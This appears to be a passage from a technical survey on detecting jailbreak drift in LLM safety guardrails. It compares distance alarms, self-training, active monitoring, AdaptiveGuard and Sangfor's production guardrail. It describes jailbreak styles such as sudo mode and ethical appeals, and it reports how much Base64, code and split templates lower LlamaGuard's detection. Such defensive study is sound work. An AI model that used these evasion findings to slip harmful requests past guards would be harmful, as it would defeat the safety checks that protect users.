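An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each prompt needs more than eight hours to read a whole window of 1,500, but only 25 minutes to read the top 75. Clustering the embeddings of those 75 can save more time, because the analyst may need to read only a few if they all use one template.

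Reading a group of prompts together can also reveal an attack that isn't apparent from any single prompt. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) gives each user message a suspicion score and retrieves related requests from other accounts. A language model then judges whether the requests together form an attack. Only a small fraction of requests need this last step, so the delay for 99% of requests stays close to that of a standard monitor. An operator could similarly have a strong model judge the top groups from an MMD alarm.

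The reviewer uses the text, the model's answers and the accounts involved to judge whether a group is harmful. If a group is harmless, the operator can add similar prompts to the reference sample and keep the rest of it. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), an advantage of finding the affected samples is that the operator doesn't have to discard all the old data. If the group is an attack, the operator can label it for the guard.

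### How often a new style is new to the guard

Retraining adds little if the guard already catches the new attack. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested how well a detector catches unfamiliar types of jailbreak. They removed one type at a time from the training data, trained a BERT-based classifier on the rest, and measured its recall on the missing type.

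| Type left out of training | What the prompt does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Invokes a mode with unrestricted access | 100% |
| Character role play | Asks the model to play a part | 96% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral argument for breaking the rules | 92% |

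Recall was 98% when the classifier was trained on every type, so most of these styles differed little from its training data. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking all involve claiming special privileges, so training on two of them probably helped the classifier detect the third. Recall was lowest for ethical appeals, which Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct type.

The drop for a truly new style could be larger. Other classifiers assigned most of the type labels and were just over 80% accurate, so some jailbreaks of the missing type probably stayed in the training data. The study also excluded random-looking strings and prompts in other languages.

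Disguises of that kind can make harmful requests much harder to catch. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard on 100 harmful requests. LlamaGuard caught 72% of them in plain English, 50% when they were split into pieces inside a template, 20% when they were hidden in code, and 12% when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

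Familiar kinds of jailbreak also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracks these changes using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on templates. For each day, the study drew ten at random to imitate novice attackers, who mostly chose templates with many votes, and experienced ones, who chose those gaining votes fastest. Another 900 come from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from online forums. Piet and colleagues relabelled these by hand because they found the original labels inadequate for training detectors. Hawkins and colleagues took most of their prompts from the same collection, so label errors may have affected their results. The benign prompts come from WildChat.

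Piet and colleagues trained a detector based on a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of labelled data. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The next experiment tested self-training. Each week, the current detector labels the new prompts as jailbreaks or benign. The operator adds the labeled prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct, and trains the next detector on everything collected so far. People label only the initial data. The table compares the miss rates of a fixed detector, self-training, and retraining with human labels.

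| Initial labelled data | Retraining | False positive rate per prompt | Fixed | Self-training | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With a month of labels and weekly updates, self-training did as well as having people label every prompt. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift. A new jailbreak was usually similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to label it correctly, and retraining on it prepared the detector for the next variation. Self-training lost most of its advantage when the initial data covered only a week, and nearly all of it when updates were also infrequent.

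Retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about saved computation, but recall at a 1% false positive rate was 97.8%, slightly below the fixed detector's 98.0%. The detector's own labels are probably least reliable for those prompts.

If the best result held on the invented service, the detector would catch 997 of the 1,000 daily attacks and flag about 10,000 benign prompts, so about one flag in 11 would be a real attack. This estimate is probably optimistic because the jailbreaks and benign prompts mostly came from different sources, which makes them easier to separate, and because the 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts reuse only 74 templates with different harmful requests. The study also covered only handwritten, single-turn jailbreaks that work with many different requests.

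A distance alarm may add little for slow drift of this kind, because the detector already keeps up with it. The alarm would be more useful if an entirely new technique appeared, because self-training would label the new attacks as benign and train the next detector to make the same mistake.

### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring for such cases. It relies on the fact that a general-purpose jailbreak, whatever it looks like, makes a model answer many different harmful requests.

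1. A moderation service checks the model's answer to each prompt. Only prompts with a harmful answer go further.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the prompt into a reusable template and the harmful request inside it. It did this correctly in 95% of tests.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model, Mistral 7B.
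4. The moderation service checks the ten answers. If they contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers prevents the common error of passing a template that produces only one kind. With a long prompt, Mistral may ignore the new request and answer the original one each time. All ten answers are then harmful in the same way, so the template fails the test.

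Active monitoring needs no labelled jailbreaks and no training. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. (One sentence in the paper's introduction wrongly calls this figure the true positive rate.) It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so active monitoring was clearly worse on familiar attacks.

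The result reversed on two kinds of attack missing from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG, which automatically search for text that will jailbreak a model. The table gives recall for attacks that produced harmful answers.

| Attack | Active monitoring | Self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

Many of the remaining misses occurred because GPT-4o-mini could not separate the request from an attack that was partly gibberish. Active monitoring also misses jailbreaks written for one particular request, because their templates don't work with other requests. Some of its false alarms came from harmless prompts that contained sensitive words, such as a request to summarize a survey about awareness of child abuse. Others came from harmful requests that Mistral answered without a jailbreak.

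The amount of computation depends mainly on how many answers the first step flags. The moderation service wrongly flagged 1.14% of answers in the study's tests. At that rate, the invented service would send about 114,000 harmless prompts a day to the later steps and need about 1.1 million extra replies from the small model. The first person to use a new jailbreak may receive the harmful answer before the test finishes, unless the operator holds the answer back.

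### Learning from unusual prompts

AdaptiveGuard combines detection and retraining in one small model. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll road company that runs a customer service chatbot. They trained GPT-2, an early language model with 137 million parameters, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. For each new prompt, AdaptiveGuard measures the Mahalanobis distance from the model's activations to the average for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones. If both distances exceed a threshold, it treats the prompt as out-of-distribution and learns from it.

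The test used 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 plain-language prompts, two thirds of which were harmful. AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as out-of-distribution, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, so it must also have flagged about 33 of the plain-language prompts, or 3.5%.

Yang and colleagues then updated AdaptiveGuard on one flagged jailbreak at a time, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. AdaptiveGuard reached its best recall on a new type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. The number of updates ranged from 2 to 38, and Base64 and translations into Zulu were among the slower types to learn.

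A model that learns a new task may lose some of its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on the plain-language prompts changed by at most 0.4 percentage points during its updates. Its median score afterward was 85%, compared with 80% for the larger LlamaGuard. Updating all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of using LoRA lowered its score to 80%.

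These results don't show that the model can safely update itself. The updates used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so the model never learned from a false alarm. On the invented service, a detector with the same recall and a false positive rate of 3.5% would flag about 350,000 benign prompts and 955 attacks a day. If the model learned to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe, about 366 of every 367 examples would be mislabeled. Someone would have to check the flagged prompts before each update.

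The detector had also been trained on 17,176 examples from a public collection to separate jailbreaks from plain language, though not to classify them as unsafe. The plain-language training prompts were all under 100 characters, which suited Transurban's customers. Jailbreak templates are often much longer, so the detector may respond partly to length.

### Sangfor's production guardrail

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, uses distance for a narrower purpose. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the system that has updated Sangfor's commercial guardrail since April 2026. They distinguish jailbreaks, which present familiar harmful requests in a new form, from harmful topics that the guardrail was never trained on, such as requests for betting advice written in ordinary language.

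To find new topics, the system embeds each conversation with a general text encoder and averages its cosine distance to the ten nearest examples in the guardrail's training data. It keeps conversations whose average distance is above the 99th percentile for the training data, then clusters them. Only clusters of at least 30 conversations go to human reviewers, who decide whether each one is a new kind of harm, benign drift or noise.

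Comparing traffic with the guardrail's training data differs from comparing it with a benign reference, because the training data also contains harmful examples. A high score means that the training data contains nothing similar, so the guardrail's verdict may be unreliable. The minimum cluster size removes isolated oddities, but it also keeps groups of fewer than 30 similar attacks from reaching review.

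Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal testing, research papers and forums instead of using the distance score to find them. Ming and colleagues say that the "open-ended variety" of these techniques makes automatic detection unreliable. Customers are the main source even for new harmful topics. The study's main results measure the retrained guardrail, so they don't show how many threats the distance score found.

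After people confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 training prompts, half harmful and half benign. For a new topic, every benign prompt closely matches the harmful ones, such as a warning about gambling alongside a betting guide. Otherwise the guardrail might learn to flag the whole subject. Another stage removes faulty examples and prioritizes prompts that the current guardrail misclassifies.

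The benign examples also matter for new styles. The original guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After retraining, the false positive rate fell to 1.7% and recall was almost unchanged. On gambling prompts, retraining raised recall from 42.6% to 98.9% and reduced the false positive rate from 17.8% to 1.5%.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate examples are weak in such languages. People then took over the work on that attack.

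Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on six of these threats. Its detector never flagged false claims about territory or misinformation that could cause physical harm, because none of those prompts registered as unusual. It flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples of the other four threats, well below the 95.5% that Yang and colleagues reported. These results support Sangfor's decision not to rely on automatic detection.

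### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Human labels | Main cost | Delay | New attacks it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alarm on windows | None for the alarm, but people must judge its cause | Analysts' time | Until a window contains enough attack prompts | Large groups of similar prompts, harmful or not |
| Weekly self-training | The first month of traffic | Retraining every week | Up to a week before it learns from new prompts | Gradual variations on known jailbreaks |
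| Active monitoring | None | Ten test replies for each suspect | Until the model has answered and the tests finish | Reusable jailbreaks that succeed, in any style |
| AdaptiveGuard | Safe and unsafe prompts, with checks before updates | Reviewing flagged prompts | Detects single prompts, then learns after a few updates | Prompts with an unusual form |
| Sangfor's guardrail | A large training set and confirmation of each threat | About two hours of work per threat, plus retraining | 16 to 24 hours per update | Unfamiliar topics, and new techniques that people report |

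Of these methods, only a distance alarm can respond to an unusual *number* of prompts when each one looks familiar, so it is the most suitable for detecting extraction. Active monitoring would miss an extraction campaign because the answers are harmless, and a jailbreak detector isn't trained to flag the campaign's prompts. For a single new jailbreak, active monitoring is more suitable because it can confirm the attack from one successful use.

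An operator could also run active monitoring on only the top-ranked prompts from each flagged window. Without the moderation step, testing 75 prompts per window would take 750 replies from the small model. With 20 flagged windows a day, the total would be 15,000 replies, compared with about 1.1 million when the moderation service chooses the suspects from all traffic. But this approach would miss any jailbreak too rare to trigger the distance alarm.
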